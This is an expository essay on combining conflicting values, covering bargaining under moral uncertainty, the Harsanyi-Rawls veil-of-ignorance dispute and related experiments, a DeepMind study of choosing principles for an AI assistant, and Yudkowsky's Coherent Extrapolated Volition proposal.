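Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply the same mathematics to a person who is unsure which moral theory is right. The most popular advice for such a person is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which means scoring each option by every theory, weighting the scores by one's confidence in the theories, and adding them up. That requires a common unit for different theories, and many philosophers doubt that one exists. Nash's solution needs no such unit, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt treat the theories as the parties to a bargain and the person's confidence in each as its weight. Unlike with Luke and Matthew, there is no fact about what would happen if these parties failed to agree.

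Weighting theories by confidence solves one problem about who counts as a party. If someone splits a theory into two identical copies and divides their confidence in it between the copies, the weighted Nash solution doesn't change. It would change if every theory had equal weight, as it did when the second party brought a relative.

The disagreement point is harder to choose, because theories don't really negotiate and so there is no actual outcome of failed talks to use. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say the task is to pick whichever point gives satisfactory advice, and they offer several candidates. One combines the worst score that each theory gives to any option. A second uses the scores expected from picking a theory at random, with odds that match one's confidence in each, and taking the option that theory ranks highest. A third uses some outside option, such as doing nothing.

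One of their examples shows how much depends on this. Abdullah has to choose among four grant applications and is divided between a form of utilitarianism that counts all sentient animals and one that counts only humans.

| Application | All animals | Humans only |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease that mostly affects humans | 15 | 9 |
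| Injecting rats with random chemicals for migraine research | −50 | 0 |

Suppose Abdullah gives each theory 50% and can also choose by lottery. If the disagreement point combines the worst scores among all four applications, (−50, 0), Nash's solution is to fund the cash transfers. But the −50 comes from the rat experiment, which nobody would seriously consider, since both theories rate the cash transfers higher. If Abdullah leaves it out, the worst scores are (10, 0), and the solution is to eradicate the disease. If the disagreement point is a random choice of theory, the solution is a lottery with a 7/9 chance of eradicating the disease and a 2/9 chance of funding the leaflets. If it is doing nothing, and both theories score that at zero, the solution is again to eradicate the disease.

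So an application with no chance of success could change which of the others gets the money. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt take this as a reason to exclude any option that is worse than another on every theory. That works here, but they choose the disagreement point by judging the results it gives, and a bargaining theory was supposed to help with that judgment.

A badly placed disagreement point can even let a theory that a person barely believes decide the outcome. Suppose someone is 99% confident in a theory that scores option X at 1 and option Y at 0, and 1% confident in a theory with the opposite scores. With the disagreement point at the worst scores, (0, 0), Nash's solution gives X a 99% chance. But if the disagreement point is an outcome that the first theory scores at −100 and the second at 0, the solution is Y for certain. Failure to agree is then so much worse by the first theory's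 scores that the solution favours the second theory, despite the first's 99% weight.

How a person groups their decisions also affects the result. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She is evenly split between total utilitarianism, which gives much more weight to the choice about money, and common-sense morality, which gives much more weight to the choice about killing. If she treats these as separate bargains, each starting from the worst scores, Nash's solution is to toss a coin for each. If she treats them as one bargain, the solution follows each theory on the issue to which it gives more weight, so she should let the two die and spend the money on reducing extinction risk. Someone who bundles issues together before a real negotiation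 has a similar influence on its outcome.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is worse than at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness. They object to its dependence on how decisions are bundled and to how it handles risk. For example, it treats splitting a charitable budget between two causes as no better than tossing a suitably weighted coin for the whole sum, though people who like to split their donations would probably disagree. They think the best argument for bargaining is that tiny probabilities of enormous stakes are somewhat less likely to dominate its decisions.

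The same choices arise in more recent work on combining value systems. *Accounting for Context* (2026), for instance, weights moral theories by a person's confidence in them and lets that confidence vary with the situation. It finds that maximising expected choiceworthiness may then violate the weak Pareto condition, so an option that every theory prefers to another may not be ranked above it. Whoever decides how context changes the weights therefore has considerable influence over the result.

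*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) includes a prompt that has a language model simulate a negotiation. The model lists everyone involved in a situation and the possible ways to handle it, works out what rational negotiators seeking mutual benefit would agree on, and treats this as the moral answer. The model therefore decides who the parties are and, unless the user specifies it, must also assume what each would have if the talks failed. In Luke and Matthew's case, assuming silence instead of noise moved nine evenings from one man to the other, and a reader who saw only the final answer would not know which the model had assumed.

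*Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (2026) looks for several agreements among groups of people with different values. It criticizes an earlier method for producing single agreements that participants could not reject. Allowing people to refuse brings the procedure closer to an actual bargain, but how much that right is worth to someone depends on what they can do instead, such as join another group whose values are close to their own.

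## Choosing a rule without knowing who you will be: Harsanyi and Rawls

Matthew could hold out for more evenings than Luke because he knew that he minded the noise less. If neither musician had known which of the two he was, neither could have used that advantage. Rawls used the same idea in his veil of ignorance, a thought experiment where people choose principles without knowing their place in society. Nobody can then favour a rule because it suits their own wealth, sex or talents. If people would agree on a rule behind the veil, its supporters can tell those who lose by it that nobody designed it against them.

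Rawls made the device famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), but the economist John Harsanyi had published a version in 1953. Their versions look almost the same, but Harsanyi concluded that people behind the veil would choose whatever gives the highest average utility, while Rawls concluded that they would put the worst off first.

### Three societies

Suppose three people must choose between three societies. The numbers are utilities, which for now everyone agrees are comparable.

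| Society | Best off | Middle | Worst off | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 12 | 9 | 1 | 7.33 |
| Y | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Z | 10 | 7 | 3 | 6.67 |

Harsanyi's chooser assumes a one-in-three chance of being in each position and maximises expected utility, the sum of each utility multiplied by its probability. For X this is 12/3 + 9/3 + 1/3, or 7.33. With equal chances, expected utility equals the average utility, so the chooser picks X, which has the highest average.

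Rawls gives his choosers no probabilities, so they compare the worst positions, which are 1, 5 and 3. The maximin rule picks the option with the best worst outcome, here Y. Rawls calls the version of this rule for a society the difference principle, which requires inequalities to benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. He applies it to income, wealth and powers rather than utility, and only after securing basic liberties and fair opportunities, which three numbers cannot represent.

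One compromise is to pick the society with the highest average among those where nobody falls below a floor. A floor of 3 rules out X, and Z has a higher average than Y, so Z wins. But a floor of 4 leaves only Y, and a floor of 1 allows X, which has the highest average of all. Whoever sets the floor can therefore choose any of the three.

### Guessing the odds

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, argues that people behind the veil cannot avoid using probabilities. Suppose someone offers you a choice between $100 if a candidate wins and $100 if the candidate loses. Whichever bet you take, you treat that result as at least as likely as the other. Similarly, a person who follows maximin acts as if the worst outcome were nearly certain.

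In the example, the required probability is lower than that but still high. If the other two positions are equally likely, Y has the highest expected utility only when the chance of being worst off is above 7/11, or about 64%. Between 50% and 64% the best choice is Z, and below 50% it is X. Harsanyi sees no reason to depart from equal chances. He adds that equal chances need not be an estimate, because they can express the moral principle that everyone's interests count equally.

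Rawls replies that this is no ordinary gamble, since people are choosing the conditions for the rest of their lives and cannot choose again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* lists three conditions under which he thinks maximin is reasonable: people have little or no basis for estimating probabilities; the maximin option guarantees them something they can live with, and they care little about getting more; and every other option could leave them with something they could not accept. Rawls later said that the first condition matters least, so a person who knew the odds might still refuse to gamble with, for example, their freedom of religion.

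If a utility of 5 is a decent life and 1 is not, these conditions support choosing Y over X. But if 3 is also a decent life, Z has no unacceptable outcome, and the argument for maximin no longer rules it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence* explains that Rawls came to accept this point. The argument for maximin alone cannot rule out what he called restricted utility, which guarantees liberties, opportunities and a social minimum and then maximises average utility.

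Rawls relied mainly on reciprocity to argue against restricted utility. Choosing Z over Y gives two people more by taking 2 units from the third, while under the difference principle the better off never gain at the expense of the worse off. He also expected people living at the minimum to feel left out and withdraw from public life, and everyone else to keep arguing about how high the minimum should be. Otsuka objects that the argument from reciprocity depends on considering unequal divisions in an order that Rawls cannot justify, and that the natural way to repair it supports restricted utility. This objection makes the case for Y over Z look considerably weaker than the case for Y over X.

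### How cautious to be

Harsanyi's best-known objection concerns a New Yorker with two job offers, a dull, badly paid one in New York and an excellent one in Chicago that can be taken only by flying there. The worst outcome of accepting the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so maximin requires staying in New York, however safe the flight. In another example, a doctor has enough antibiotic for one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Harsanyi argues that under the difference principle, the doctor should give the drug to the patient with cancer.

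Rawls agreed that maximin is a poor guide to most decisions. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974), he insisted that maximin as a standard of fair distribution and maximin as a rule for uncertain choices are "two very different things", and the New Yorker's decision is relevant only to the rule for uncertain choices. He also left medical care to other principles, so the second example is a better argument against always favouring the worst off than against his whole theory.

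Rawls also denied that people behind his veil of ignorance are unusually timid. They do not know whether they enjoy risk, and even a keen gambler has reason to protect the freedom to gamble. Similarly, careful and careless drivers both have reason to buy insurance.

Harsanyi's rule can also be cautious, because it averages utilities rather than incomes. Suppose the numbers in the table are incomes instead, and each doubling of income adds the same amount of utility. Average utility is then highest where the product of the three incomes is highest. The products are 108 for X, 125 for Y and 210 for Z, so Harsanyi's chooser picks Z. If the utility of an income *x* is −1/*x*², which describes a much more cautious person, the chooser picks Y.

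Harsanyi infers these utilities from the risks people would accept. Rawls objected that a taste for gambling has no moral significance. Harsanyi replied that the risks people would accept show how much they care about things. In his example, someone who would face serious financial danger to go to university evidently wants to go very badly. That seems right about the student, but two people who want something equally badly may still differ in how much they dislike uncertainty.

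### What the choosers know

Harsanyi and Rawls also disagree about what people should know behind the veil. Harsanyi's chooser knows everybody's circumstances and preferences, but doesn't know which person they will be. He argues that other people's lives have to be judged by those people's own tastes. To decide whether a dormitory should serve a lot of fish, you need to know whether the students like fish, and your own opinion of it is irrelevant.

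This requires interpersonal comparisons, the kind that made Ruth and Omar's case so difficult. Harsanyi argues that they have a definite meaning because the same psychological laws apply to everyone. If you had another person's body, upbringing and history, you would presumably have their preferences too, so comparing the two of you means comparing your present life with one you might have had. He admits that these judgements are often wrong, but people make them whenever they decide which friend most needs their time.

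Rawls takes away much more information. His choosers do not know their own values or religion, or how rich their society is. They know general facts about economics and psychology, and they want rights, income and opportunities, which are useful for almost any way of life. He wanted them to be able to judge existing preferences as well as existing laws. If a segregated society has taught many of its members to want segregation, a chooser who averages preference satisfaction will count those wishes in favour of segregation.

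Critics answer that people who know so little about themselves are all alike, so their unanimous agreement is one person's choice repeated. Rawls replied that they are still committing themselves to one another. Each must pick principles they could willingly follow in any position, and the person with 1 unit in X would find that hard. Harsanyi turned this argument against Y, saying that if an ancestor had chosen it behind the veil, everyone except the worst off could legitimately complain about what they had lost.

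The choosers also pick from a list of principles that Rawls took from the history of philosophy, so he chose their options as well as the conditions. Others have designed the choice differently. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that people behind the veil would give extra weight to the worst off without giving them absolute priority.

Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that neither Rawls nor Harsanyi made a mistake in decision theory. Rawls built ideals of autonomy and reciprocity into his version of the veil, while Harsanyi built in an impersonal concern for everyone's utility. If so, we cannot use the veil to settle which rule is fair, because its designer must decide what fairness requires before choosing what to hide. The worst-off person in X could accept the idea of a veil and still ask why the designer chose Harsanyi's version.

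### Harsanyi's argument without a veil

Harsanyi had another argument for adding up utilities, and this one needs no veil. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out his aggregation theorem. It covers a fixed population and lotteries over possible outcomes, and it assumes three things:

1. For each person, the ranking of lotteries by how good they are for that person follows the axioms of expected utility theory.
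2. The overall ranking of lotteries follows them too.
3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for somebody, it is better overall.

It follows that the overall ranking orders every lottery *p* by a sum:

V(p) = Σᵢ Σₓ p(x) × uᵢ(x)

Here *p(x)* is the probability of outcome *x*, and *uᵢ(x)* is its utility for person *i*, measured on a suitable scale. The theorem proves that such scales exist but provides no way to compare a unit of one person's well-being with a unit of another's.

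People who value equality may reject the third assumption. Suppose one coin toss gives 10 units to either Ruth or Omar and nothing to the other, while a second toss gives both of them 10 or both nothing. Each person has the same prospects either way, so the assumption implies that the two tosses are equally good overall. An egalitarian would prefer the second because Ruth and Omar always end up with the same amount.

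Amartya Sen and John Weymark object to calling the result utilitarianism. The utilities in the sum are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which come from rankings of gambles and may not measure well-being. Suppose getting 5 units of well-being for sure is as good for someone as a coin toss between 1 unit and 12. The von Neumann–Morgenstern utility of 5 units is then halfway between the utilities of 1 and 12 units, although the halfway point in well-being is 6.5. Adding up these utilities is therefore different from adding up well-being.

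Greaves replies that "well-being" had no exact scale before decision theory, so Harsanyi was entitled to supply one, and calls the dispute a "semantic storm in a teacup". Even if Greaves is right about the word, the choice of scale affects how much the sum favours the worse off, so people who disagree about how much to favour them have reason to care which scale Harsanyi used.

### Students choose a rule

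Harsanyi and Rawls used argument to work out what people would choose, and in the 1980s a group of political scientists began testing this by asking people to choose. Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987), in *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, tested whether groups would agree unanimously and whether they would pick the difference principle. Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, report a larger series of experiments with students in Manitoba, Maryland, Florida and Warsaw.

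Groups of five first studied four principles using examples like this one, in which each distribution has five income classes. The table gives household incomes in dollars, and the averages assume the classes are equally large.

| Distribution | Lowest income | Highest income | Gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,000 | 32,000 | 20,000 | 21,600 |
| 2 | 13,000 | 28,000 | 15,000 | 20,000 |
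| 3 | 14,000 | 31,000 | 17,000 | 21,200 |
| 4 | 15,000 | 21,000 | 6,000 | 18,200 |

Maximising the lowest income leads to distribution 4. Maximising the average income leads to distribution 1 if there is no constraint, distribution 3 if no income can be below $14,000, and distribution 2 if the gap between the highest and lowest incomes can be at most $15,000.

In the basic design, the students took a test on the principles and made four practice choices for small sums. The group then discussed which principle to adopt, usually for about 25 minutes, and could add principles of its own. If they agreed unanimously by secret ballot, the experimenters used their principle to select a distribution, gave each student a random place in it and paid them accordingly. If they did not agree, the experimenters picked a distribution at random.

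Of the 81 groups that chose a principle, only one chose to maximise the lowest income and ten chose to maximise the average. About three in four chose to maximise the average with a floor on incomes. The pattern was similar in all four places, even in Poland, which was then under communist rule. Every North American group that had to agree unanimously did so. Seven Polish groups failed to agree, but the experimenters there had asked for a vote after five minutes and stopped at the first impasse.

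The students wanted a guaranteed minimum but worried that a high one would discourage work. One said that if the minimum were too low, "a lot of people are going to be starving". Frohlich and Oppenheimer quote the philosopher R. M. Hare's similar 1973 criticism of Rawls. Hare argued that people insure a house against fire because losing it would be a calamity, and that this is a reason to guarantee a minimum, but not necessarily the highest possible one.

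Frohlich and Oppenheimer conclude that the results support neither Harsanyi nor Rawls. The evidence against Harsanyi is weaker than it looks, because the students were offered a rule that maximises average income, while he recommends maximising average utility. Someone who values each extra dollar less than the last could follow his rule and still want an income floor, as the calculation for the three societies showed. The evidence against Rawls is indirect, since nobody's liberties or lifetime prospects were at stake. But the students preferred the kind of compromise that Rawls found hardest to argue against.

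They agreed less about how high the floor should be. The average floor was between about $10,300 and $11,300 in the three North American locations and about $19,700 in Warsaw. Agreeing to have a floor therefore left open much of the question of how much the worst off would get.

The laboratory veil was also thin, since it hid which income the students would draw but not who they were. One told the group about "planning to be making a hell of a lot of money" later in life. Frohlich and Oppenheimer accept that a consensus has ethical weight only if people reached it impartially, and that a strong link between people's backgrounds and their choices would be evidence that they had not.

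### Choosing a principle for an AI assistant

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel proposed using the veil to ask which principles should govern AI. He expected people to choose different principles for different systems, because a personal assistant raises different questions from a system with more autonomy. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) describes how Gabriel and others at the AI company DeepMind then tried the idea.

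They recruited 2,508 people for five online studies. Each participant harvested trees in a group of four whose fields ranged from sparse to dense, and chose a principle for an AI assistant. The assistant could either help the most disadvantaged players or maximize the total harvest by helping those with the densest fields. Some participants knew their own field when they chose and others did not. The other three players were computer programs, but only participants in the fourth study learned this beforehand.

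In the first four studies, people behind the veil were more likely to choose the principle that helped the disadvantaged, with odds between 2.2 and 9.3 times those of people who knew their field. In the fifth study, the researchers replaced the descriptions of the principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B", kept the bar charts of the results, and found no significant effect of the veil. They suggest that people may reason less effectively about moral questions without verbal descriptions of the principles, although those behind the veil still mentioned fairness more often. The words "most disadvantaged" in the earlier descriptions may also have nudged people towards one answer. Neither explanation is secure, because the analysis included only 196 people and could easily have missed a modest effect.

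After the harvest, the researchers assigned each participant a random field and asked which principle they would choose for another round. In the second study, some people who had chosen to help the disadvantaged now stood to gain by switching. Of these, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil kept to their choice, compared with 30% of those who had known their field. This is some evidence that people can still accept such a choice once they know their position, as Rawls hoped. However, the second round was hypothetical, so participants gave up nothing by keeping to the principle.

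People's explanations also predicted their choices much better than their attitudes to risk did. In the first study, whether someone mentioned fairness accounted for about 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, and attitude to risk for about 6.5%. Participants gave these explanations after choosing, so some may have been justifying a choice they had made for other reasons. If the explanations are accurate, participants seem to have brought ideas of fairness with them, whereas in Rawls's theory people behind the veil choose for their own interests and fairness comes only from what they do not know.

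The studies offered only two principles, and neither was the average with a floor that most of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups preferred. Weidinger and colleagues recommend testing such hybrids. Until someone does, the majority for helping the disadvantaged shows only that people preferred it to the one alternative they were offered. Weidinger and colleagues also cite a 2019 paper by Huang, Greene and Bazerman, *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good*, which sounds closer to Harsanyi's prediction. The effect of a veil may depend a good deal on the question people answer behind it.

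### From a choice to a justification

Frohlich and Oppenheimer think that philosophers have failed to agree about justice partly because they reason alone, and that experiments can do better. Weidinger and colleagues say, more cautiously, that evidence can inform the choice of principles for AI but cannot settle it, because the question is about what people ought to do.

Experiments can show that a philosopher's prediction about what real people would choose is wrong, and they can test whether people keep to a rule after learning that it hurts them. Rawls needed principles that people could live with, so evidence that they abandon one would count against it. But if most students in an experiment reject the difference principle, Rawls can reply that they reasoned badly or knew too much about themselves, and Harsanyi can reply that a student who ignored the probabilities was irrational. To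 answer them, the experimenter has to argue that the laboratory's conditions were the right ones, and counting the students' choices can't show that.

Participants also have a reason to accept the result that others lack. A student who voted for an income floor and then drew the lowest income had agreed to take that chance. Someone who lives under the same rule but didn't vote on it can learn only that other people chose it from a list someone else wrote, before those voters knew how it would affect them.

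## Coherent extrapolated volition

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is the proposal that an AI should work out what people would want if they had thought for longer and knew much more than anyone does now about the world and themselves, and should act where those wishes agree. Rawls, by contrast, imagined people who choose principles without knowing who they are. Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), proposed CEV in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) as the goal for an AI powerful enough to settle humanity's future. He thought programmers had no right to write their own moral principles into such a system. The essay describes the goal but not how to build an AI that pursues it, which Yudkowsky considered a harder problem.

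### The boxes and the diamond

Fred has to choose between two boxes and wants the diamond that is in one of them. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls Fred's request his decision, and says that his volition is for box B, because Fred would ask for B if he knew where the diamond was. A friend who knows this and gives him box A does what Fred asked without helping him.

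This case is easy because the better-informed Fred knows only one fact that the real Fred doesn't. Yudkowsky then imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who is asked how to program an AI. Fred would need years of education to answer, and his answer might depend on how those years went. But some of his present wishes already apply, since he would not want a machine to turn the solar system into paperclips.

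The definition of CEV has several clauses that say how to get from what people want now to what they would want:

1. Knew more: Fred asks for box B once he knows where the diamond is.
2. Thought faster: Fred plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but with another week's thought he would find a simpler way.
3. Were more the people we wished we were: Fred decides to kill Steve, supposedly to protect others. His real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. With less hatred he would be horrified by the plan, so the murder is not part of his volition.
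4. Had grown up farther together: the AI predicts how people would influence one another, because nobody forms their values alone.
5. Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated: people's own wishes determine which of their desires and traits count.
6. Interpreted as we wish that interpreted: the procedure can rewrite or replace itself.

The first five clauses of Yudkowsky's definition mostly concern what Baum calls measurement, which is finding out what people want. Yudkowsky also settled standing, or whose preferences count, by including all of humankind. Two further phrases concern aggregation, or how to combine those preferences. Under them, the AI should act where the extrapolation "converges rather than diverges" and where people's wishes "cohere rather than interfere".

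### When the AI should act

Yudkowsky uses three quantities to judge how far to trust an extrapolated wish. Spread is how unpredictable the wish is, as when someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if they got one and complain if they didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as they are now. The distance is short if Fred would agree as soon as he heard where the diamond is. It is medium for sparing Steve, which would seem obvious to Fred only after long argument and reflection. It is long if the wish would make no sense to him. Yudkowsky called these quantities ad hoc and expected to replace them.

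Coherence is strong agreement between many people's extrapolated wishes, with little spread or muddle and no strong opposition. It differs from a majority vote because the strength of wishes counts as well as the number of people who hold them. A weak and muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. Yudkowsky gives no formula for this, but if the AI multiplied the number of people by the strength of their wishes, the 10% would have to care more than six times as much to win. To check whether they did, the AI would need the kind of interpersonal comparison that was missing in Ruth and Omar's case.

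Baum points out that strength poses a further difficulty because many people have values they refuse to trade for anything. One person may hold that nobody should ever pollute heavily, and another that nobody should ever restrict how people drive. Taken literally, both values are infinitely strong, and they conflict. A designer could set a maximum strength, but that would misrepresent people who mean what they say.

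The AI also needs more agreement to bring about a specific future than to prevent one. Yudkowsky imagines that people in the distant future would probably place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could understand. That prediction is a fairly good reason for the AI to stop people destroying cheesecake, but a poor reason to fill their lives with it. If people's wishes are too chaotic to predict, the AI should ask a programmer or shut down.

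Where people want different things, the AI leaves them alone. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a reference page that Yudkowsky and others last updated in August 2023, uses pizza as an example. Even after learning more, almost everyone would prefer not to be turned into paperclips, but they might never agree on the best topping. The AI should therefore stop people from being turned into paperclips and let them choose their own toppings. LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, quotes a similar explanation from him that "coherent" describes the parts of people's wishes that the AI may act on, and does not mean that all their wishes will be compatible.

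### A first procedure that can replace itself

Yudkowsky meant CEV to be an initial dynamic, a first procedure that could replace itself with something better. Its main task would be to find out what procedure people would want. The answer might be an improved way of extrapolating wishes, a constitution, a legislature or no AI at all. He accepted that "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum", so programmers would have to write a first version good enough to find this out. But they would not have to foresee every error, because the procedure could find and correct its own mistakes.

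CEV is a reasonable response to the regress of procedures. Somebody has to choose the first procedure, but that person's mistakes need not last forever. An example on Arbital is the ancient Greeks building the first superintelligent AI. If they had programmed in their own values, it might have spent eternity arranging glorious deaths in battle. With CEV, it could have worked out what they would think after centuries of learning and argument.

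A simpler plan would be to give each person what they individually would want. Yudkowsky thought this might be a good final arrangement but a bad first one. If each person's wishes governed only their own life, nobody could change the rules for how different people's wishes interact, so any mistake in those rules would be permanent. People could start with a collective procedure and switch to an individual one later, but he saw no way to switch in the other direction.

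The programmers would also have to decide permanently who counts as an individual. A six-month-old baby does not want to become an adult human, so an AI that extrapolated only the baby's own wishes might turn the baby into something very strange, which Yudkowsky calls a "super-infant". If the AI started with humanity's collective volition instead, other people's wishes for the baby would count too, and humanity could later decide whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees.

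A collective start can also lead to decisions that cannot be reversed. Yudkowsky admits that if 80% of people remained selfish after extrapolation, they might vote to exclude the other 20% from the next version of the procedure. The 20% could not then vote themselves back in. When a questioner asked for rights that no majority could remove, he refused because he expected that if he wrote down ten rights, at least three would be wrong. He thought humanity's extrapolated wishes would probably produce a bill of rights anyway.

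Yudkowsky left the programmers only a veto, with no power to adjust the outcome. They could switch the AI off before it took effect, or let a "Last Judge" approve or reject the predicted outcome. He would allow them about three attempts at defining CEV, because with many more they could keep trying until they found an outcome they liked. Even three would give them some influence, since they could reject two futures that humanity's extrapolated wishes had supposedly endorsed.

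### Advice with the name removed

Yudkowsky says that the programmers are "ordinary shmucks" and deserve no larger vote than anyone else. But they would still choose CEV, so he needs a reason for other people to accept it. He imagines a man called Dennis who thinks fairness requires that he own the world. Other people may advise Yudkowsky on how to treat such claims, but he will delete their names before reading the advice. An adviser then gains nothing by writing "give the world to me", so even a selfish one does best to tell him to ignore people like Dennis.

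Yudkowsky tests the idea by imagining that programmers from al-Qaeda are building the machine. They are technically brilliant, keep all their political and religious beliefs, and fear making a mistake that would ruin the future of Islam. They ask what they would advise an atheistic American Jew who was building the same machine. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be pointless, because he would refuse. They need advice that could rescue him from errors he doesn't know he is making, and that they would be willing to follow themselves. Yudkowsky thinks they would give him the advice that leads to CEV, which is to extrapolate a wiser self instead of trusting his present one, and to include the whole world, since they could not persuade him to include only Muslims.

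Deleting names works like a thin veil of ignorance because it hides who is giving the advice, but the advisers still know what they believe. The al-Qaeda programmers want the AI to extrapolate a fairly long way because they expect everyone to end up accepting Islam. Yudkowsky presumably doesn't expect this. They can accept the same procedure partly because they expect different results from it. The voters in Malkevitch's election, by contrast, knew what each rule would produce and could not agree on a rule.

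Arbital presents this kind of agreement as one of CEV's main attractions, comparing it to two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron but can both accept an experiment as the way to find out. The page concedes that people will find it easier to agree on CEV before they see its answer. The comparison helps if the parties are making different guesses about one question, because the physicist who turns out to be wrong has learned something and has a reason to accept the result. If the al-Qaeda programmers and Yudkowsky would still want different things with full knowledge, the losing side won't have learned that it was wrong, so it lacks that reason to accept the result. Yudkowsky also wrote the advice for both sides, and real opponents might have told him to build nothing.

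Yudkowsky accepts that the programmers keep some responsibility. "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision," he writes, and how they do it affects the result. Two satisfactory initial definitions of volition might improve themselves until they reach different end states, each best by its own standard. Similarly, the threshold that a group keeps in Barbera and Jackson's model can depend on where the group started.

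This did not worry Yudkowsky much, as long as people ended up in what he calls "a Nice Place to Live". He notes that a bird singing outside the programmers' window might affect history just as much. But unlike the bird, a programmer who understood which futures different definitions would produce could choose between them. The argument is therefore most reassuring if the programmers know little about the results.

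### What Yudkowsky changed

Yudkowsky revised the proposal before he had finished publishing it. In one passage, he calls the essay "already obsolete" two days after writing it. He had confused CEV as a first procedure with CEV as a system that people might live under. The rules about coherence, including the higher bar for action, suited the second purpose better. In a first procedure, they could make change so difficult that people would be stuck with the programmers' original choices. He now thought that a strong enough win should be able to replace the procedure without a compromise.

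Critics of Buchanan and Tullock had the same worry about unanimity. Requiring less agreement helps people escape a bad starting point, but it also makes it easier for the selfish 80% to exclude everyone else. Yudkowsky did not say how decisive a win should be.

He added that in 2005 he might abandon CEV entirely, but he did not. The Arbital page still treats CEV as the ideal goal for a superintelligence whose builders are extremely confident that they can give it a complicated goal. For a first attempt, the page recommends a more limited AI that carries out particular tasks instead of CEV. A project's members could agree in advance to try CEV afterwards.

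The page also has a new answer to the problem of a selfish majority. The AI would first extrapolate everyone, then separately extrapolate the project's contributors, weighted by how much each contributed. The contributors' extrapolated selves could accept or reject the result for everyone but not edit it. If they rejected it, the AI would run the procedure again without the parts of people's extrapolated decision-making that would ignore others' welfare if given unchecked power. If the contributors also rejected the second result, the AI would shut down.

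One argument for the second stage is that someone who thinks it acceptable to act without regard for others can hardly complain when the contributors disregard their wishes. This is a better justification than most, because it relies on a principle that the person who loses already accepts. But it does not apply to someone who cares about other people and disagrees about what is good for them, such as a believer who wants to save everyone's soul. The second stage also gives the contributors a veto that nobody else has, which is difficult to reconcile with the claim that programmers deserve no larger vote.

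The Arbital page gives mixed reasons for granting standing to all living humans and no one else. It leaves out animals partly because they cannot object or withdraw their support, and says that people who care about animals can use their own influence to protect them. Young children and uncontacted tribes cannot object either, but the page includes them because leaving them out seems unfair and might offend their relatives. It also describes living people as the simplest group for everyone to agree on.

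A commenter on the page doubts that equal weighting is the obvious choice. One person might give equal weight to every living human, another to everyone who has ever lived, and a rich person might prefer to weight people by their present influence. If the aim is to avoid conflict, the commenter argues, it is natural to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to fight the plan. Equal weights would sharply reduce the influence of almost every AI researcher, investor and regulator. Bargaining theory supports the commenter's argument, since people who would be powerful without a deal will want more from one.

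### One person, several ideal selves

Even with only one person to extrapolate, a designer has to choose which improved version of that person to consult. Baum asks whether the person should reflect alone or with others, for how long, and what the AI should do if contradictions remain. Yudkowsky wants people to grow up together because he expects society to make them kinder. Baum replies that groups also suffer from groupthink and favour their own members, and that people working largely alone produced much of the best moral philosophy.

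Baum also doubts that more reflection always improves people's values. After careful thought, the philosopher David Benatar concluded that it is wrong to have children, which implies that humanity should die out. Baum assumes that Benatar did not want this before studying the question, and regards the later view as worse. A supporter of CEV could reply that Baum is judging the conclusion by an unreflective standard that Benatar had reason to give up. The supporter could add that few people share Benatar's conclusion, and that under Yudkowsky's original rules a ban on having children would need very wide agreement because it would rule out most possible futures. But this second reply depends on most people not reaching Benatar's conclusion after similar reflection, and Baum notes that nobody may yet know how typical such cases are.

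Philosophers had already debated a similar idea in ideal-adviser theories, which hold that what is good for you is what a fully informed and rational version of you would want for you. Peter Railton put this in terms of what the adviser would want your actual self to want. His wording matters for an objection in the online essay *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, which argues that learning more destroys desires, since someone who already knows a film has no reason to watch it. A commenter answers that such a person can still recommend the film to a friend. In the same way, an extrapolated self can advise the present self without sharing all its desires.

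In the essay's other example, which is harder to answer, a forager who wants to become a great hunter might, with a different education, have become a vegetarian mathematician. According to the essay, neither set of values is what he "really" wants. The mathematician could advise the forager on how to hunt, but might first have to decide whether hunting is worthwhile, and a different education might have led to another answer.

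David Sobel, one of the main critics of ideal-adviser theories, calls a similar problem "too many voices". A person's outlook changes over the years, so there may be a different ideal adviser for each stage of life. Connie Rosati doubts that one adviser could fully understand all the lives a person might lead. To compare life as a monk with life as a trader, the adviser would have to appreciate each as the person living it would, but the qualities that make a monk contented may make it impossible to see what the trader enjoys. If the adviser tried the lives one after another, experience of the first might bias their view of the second. Forgetting the first would remove that bias but also make the two hard to compare.

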